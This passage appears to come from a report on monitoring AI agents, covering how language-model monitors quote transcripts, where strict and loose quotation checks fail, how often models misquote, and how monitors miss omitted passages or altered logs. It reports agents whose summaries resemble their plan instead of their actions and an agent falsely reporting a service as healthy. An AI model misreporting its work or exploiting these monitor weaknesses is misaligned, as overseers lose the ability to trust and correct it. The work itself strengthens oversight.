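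A summary can't replace a log because it normally leaves out most actions, since few readers want a list of every file the agent opened. The share of omitted actions was about the same whether or not the session later needed human correction, so readers can't treat a sparse report as a warning sign. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what the agent had done.

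Asking a model to keep a log as it works doesn't reliably solve this. One test in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) required models to report which stage of a task they had reached. Much of the decline in accuracy during the task came from missing reports and from tool calls made in place of reports, and far less came from wrong values. Most models also failed to stop reporting when the task ended. A harness avoids both missing and extra entries by writing one for each call.

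### Monitoring by quotation

Complete records are often too long for people to read. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had so many transcripts from its tests that it used language models to search them for cheating. A model used this way is called a monitor here. It reads a transcript and reports whether it contains a certain kind of behavior.

According to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), monitors sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. The paper recommends making the monitor cite the relevant parts of the transcript, which reduces false reports and helps people check the rest. The monitor can do this by quoting the transcript, and ordinary software can then search for the quotation. The table shows four ways relying on quotations can fail when the monitor has to report deleted backups.

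| Problem | Example | What a supervisor gets |
|---|---|---|
| A strict check rejects a true finding | The agent deleted a backup, but the monitor misspells its name in the quotation | No finding |
| A loose check accepts an altered quotation | The transcript contains "did not delete", and the monitor quotes "did delete" | A false finding marked as verified |
| The monitor omits a passage | It quotes the deletion of a spare copy but not the deletion of the last one | An exact quotation and a wrong verdict |
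| The monitor overlooks a change | A line has disappeared from the log, and the monitor reports that it matches the saved copy | A false assurance |

Suppose the monitor copies each token correctly 99.95% of the time, independently of the others. A 50-token quotation, or about two sentences, is exact with a probability of

0.9995⁵⁰ ≈ 97.5%

and twenty such quotations are all exact with a probability of

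0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

If software discards every finding whose quotation doesn't match, it loses about 25 of every 1,000 true findings that rest on a single quotation. A second attempt would recover almost all of these if the errors were random, because only about one quotation in 1,600 would fail twice. It would help much less if some passages were hard for the model to copy.

A model is more likely to copy a shorter quotation exactly. Twenty quotations of 10 tokens each would all be exact about 90% of the time. But a short phrase is more likely to occur in several places, so it may not identify the passage.

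Errors in quoting real logs probably aren't independent. Logs often repeat the same lines with small changes, and in the copying tests described earlier, repetition made models less accurate. Wrong quotations would therefore probably cluster in the most repetitive transcripts, although those tests didn't measure quotation from logs. If all the wrong quotations in the example fell in 5% of the transcripts, about half the quotations in those transcripts would be wrong. These could be among the most important transcripts to review, such as one in which an agent repeated a failing command for hours.

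### How accurate are models' quotations?

The best recent models can quote short passages of ordinary prose almost perfectly. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of medical guidelines and 222 synthetic clinical questions. The models had to support every claim in their answers with a short word-for-word quotation. The table shows seven of the models.

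| Model | Exact quotations | Exact, or with minor changes in format or an ellipsis | Claims fully supported by these quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 100% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 100% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 97.4% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.5% | 94.5% | 60.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 61.7% | 78.8% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8% | 66.2% | 13.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8% | 69.0% | 24.9% |

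Gemini 3.8 Flash made no errors in 682 quotations from medical guidelines, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. Error rates may be higher for agents' logs, which contain more repetition, code and random identifiers.

The choice of model matters when trying to save money on monitoring, because a strict check would reject most findings from a cheap model that misquotes more than half the time, even if the model had understood the transcript correctly.

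Accuracy also depends on the task and the instructions. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) tested how often models quoted parents' exact words from ten interviews. Only 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotations were exact, about half its rate on the medical guidelines. The prompt called for concerns in the parents' own words but didn't explicitly require exact wording. That can't fully explain the low rate, because DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 95.0% with the same instructions.

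### Strict and loose matching

Strictly checking a model's quotations protects against invented evidence but can turn a small copying error into a wrong verdict. In *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a model checks whether an agent's files contain certain business rules and must supply a continuous quotation for each rule it marks as present. Software changes the verdict to "absent" if the quotation doesn't occur in the files. It ignores differences in spacing and capitalization, but one wrong word is enough to make a rule that is in the files count as missing.

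Differences in format can cause far more quotations to be rejected than wrong words do. In *TenetBench* (2026), a model judged whether answers violated professional codes of ethics and quoted the offending part of each answer. The table shows what happened to the quotations behind 1,343 verdicts.

| Result of the search | Quotations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found word for word | 837 | 62.3% |
| Present, but quoted without formatting symbols | 288 | 21.4% |
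| Shortened or reordered | 133 | 9.9% |
| Not in the answer | 85 | 6.3% |

The formatting symbols included the asterisks that make text bold. A check that required an exact match would have discarded 506 verdicts, although only 85 of the quotations were missing from the answers. A monitoring system can avoid this by treating a failed match as a reason to try again or ask a person, not as evidence that nothing happened.

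Looser matching rescues such quotations but can also accept changes in meaning. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) uses a program that labels a quotation "exact" if it is at least 80% similar to a passage. The similarity is

2 × matching characters / total characters in both texts

Suppose the source is "The agent did not delete the backup", which has 35 characters. Without the word *not*, the quotation has 31 characters, all of which match. Its similarity is 62/66, or 94%, so the program would label it exact. A threshold of 95% would reject this quotation, but it would accept the same omission in a sentence of 100 characters, where the similarity is 98%.

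The same formula can make the program reject a perfect quotation. If a 100-character quotation comes from a 900-character passage, the similarity is at most 200/1,000, or 20%, and the program would label the quotation inaccurate. Comparing the quotation with a stretch of similar length would fix that error, but it wouldn't solve the problem with *not*.

A safer check ignores only differences that can't change the meaning, such as curly versus straight quotation marks. Which differences are harmless depends on the text. Capitalization rarely matters in a sentence from an interview, but on many computers *Backup* and *backup* are two different files. Allowing an ellipsis, as the clinical test did, can also hide a missing *not*.

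Automatic checks can also fail on very short quotations. Eve, an assistant for lawyers, colors each quotation by how well it matches the user's documents, but it can't verify quotations of fewer than 20 characters, which include most dates, sums of money and account numbers.

### Passages the monitor doesn't quote

Software that checks quotations can't catch a passage the monitor skips, because there is no quotation to check. Models can also quote too little even when they quote accurately. In the clinical test, Claude Opus 5 attached at least one accurate quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. In one example, it recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy and quoted a sentence that gave the dose and purpose but not the starting week.

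Most of the missing evidence was in the text the model had read. When a second model searched the same sections, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. In another test, when the prompt explicitly required quotations to support every part of a claim, most models gave better support, but the accuracy of their quotations hardly changed. Copying a passage accurately and choosing enough text to support a claim are therefore partly separate skills.

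These models were supporting their own answers, which is easier than searching a transcript for unknown problems. Yang and colleagues came closer to monitoring by building a checker, based on GPT-6 Astra, that compares each claim in an agent's report with the earlier record and gives the evidence for its verdict. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model found only 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

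Both versions could search the complete record, so the difference came from how the researchers organized the task. Dubois and colleagues similarly recommend splitting long transcripts into parts, because monitors often struggle with long inputs. A separate answer for each part would also show that the monitor had processed it, although the monitor could still miss something in it.

### Changed records

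A monitor may also have to judge whether a record is still correct or complete. If it does this by comparing a log with a saved copy, it may miss removed lines, as models often did in the tests described earlier. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* gives related evidence on how models handle records with gaps.

In that study, *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), four models had to judge whether cited documents were still in force or had been replaced by newer ones. With a correct list of replacements, the models did nearly as well as a program that looked up each document. The researchers then removed some entries from the list. For those documents, the models caught markedly fewer replacements than they did with the texts alone, and they usually didn't comment on the discrepancy.

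The models gave more weight to the incomplete list than to signs of replacement in the documents. When the researchers labeled the list as unverified or incomplete, three of the four models recovered most of the lost accuracy, but their false alarms also returned. The experiment suggests that a monitor may overlook a problem if an official-looking record contains no sign of it, although the models didn't compare two versions of a log.

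Ordinary software can detect changes to a saved log much more reliably than a model can. The harness can compute a long hash of the log when saving it and again before anyone uses it, and any change will almost certainly produce a different hash. Software should also compare the hashes, because matching two strings of 64 random characters is an exact comparison that a model can get wrong.

### Letting software supply the words

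Developers can reduce misquotation by limiting what a model can write. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) introduced an early example, GopherCite, which marked quotations with a special syntax so that software could ensure they came word for word from a source. People then judged whether each quotation supported the answer, and their judgments helped train the system. GopherCite could also decline to answer.

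Constrained decoding can enforce exact wording. While the model writes a quotation, software blocks every token that doesn't continue some passage in the source. If the only sentence that begins "The agent did" continues with *not*, the model can't leave that word out. But if the log contains both "Deleted 12 files" and "Deleted 120 files", both are allowed, so the model can still quote the wrong one.

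In 2024, Khan and colleagues used checked quotations in experiments on debates between models. Two models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read, and software marked which of their quotations matched the text. The judge could therefore trust that the marked words appeared in the story, but still had to decide which debater had used them fairly.

Current citation features often avoid having the model copy text. Willison describes a method called deterministic quoting, in which software copies the quotation from the source so that the model can't alter it. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a similar feature for Claude. The software divides a document into sentences or other pieces, Claude outputs a reference to one or more of them, and the software inserts the corresponding text. Some coding agents similarly use line tags to mark text for editing.

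Because software extracts the cited text, Anthropic guarantees that every citation points to a valid place in the documents, but not that every statement has a citation. If a prompt asks for an answer only in JSON, for example, the request succeeds but the answer may have few citations or none. Developers who need a source for each value have to check that each one has a citation.

Quotations from PDFs come from the text that the software extracted from the file. The test with the Canadian report showed that text stored in a PDF can differ from the printed page, so a quotation can match the extracted text exactly and still contain a misread word.

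Tools for auditing models have also moved toward references. Petri, which originated at Anthropic, tests models in simulated conversations and has another model judge the transcripts. The original judge returned scores and quoted passages (Petri, *Scorer*). In the current version, the judge's explanations link to the messages behind each conclusion (Meridian Labs, *Inspect Petri*).

Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* describes how Inspect Scout, a tool for analyzing transcripts, links a monitor's explanation to the messages it cites. The software numbers the messages M1, M2 and so on, and prompts the monitor to include these numbers in its explanation. It then turns each number into a link to the original message. The monitor has to copy only a few characters, and the reader can follow the link to see the exact text.

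A wrong message number can still refer to a real message, just as a wrong short name can still refer to a real file in harnesses that use them. A quotation with the wrong words usually fails to match, which reveals the error. Developers could ask for both a message number and a short quotation, then check that the words occur in that message. The number would also help identify the right passage in repetitive logs, where the same words may appear in dozens of places.

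### What a match leaves open

Verifying a quotation shows that the words occur in the text, but their significance depends partly on who wrote them. If a transcript contains "All tests passed", the words may come from the test program, the agent's report or a file the agent read. Only the test program's output is direct evidence of the test result. The harness can attach the source to each quotation because it recorded which messages came from the agent and which came from tools.

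Quoted words can also come from the right kind of source and still not support the conclusion. In the case of the "deployed and healthy" service, a monitor could have quoted the healthy result exactly, but that result was for the old version. To catch the mistake, the monitor would also have had to compare the version in the result with the version the agent had just sent.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a US court rule that sets a 30-day deadline for certain appeals. A model can cite the rule correctly and still give wrong advice if another provision applies to the user's case, such as the 60-day deadline for cases that involve the federal government.

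Models can misjudge evidence even when they have the relevant records. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model decide whether recorded tool calls supported agents' claims, then checked 99 of its decisions by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims they found unsupported, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

Checking quotations also can't show whether a monitor has missed anything relevant. To estimate how much it misses, Dubois and colleagues recommend that people also review a sample of transcripts in which it found nothing.
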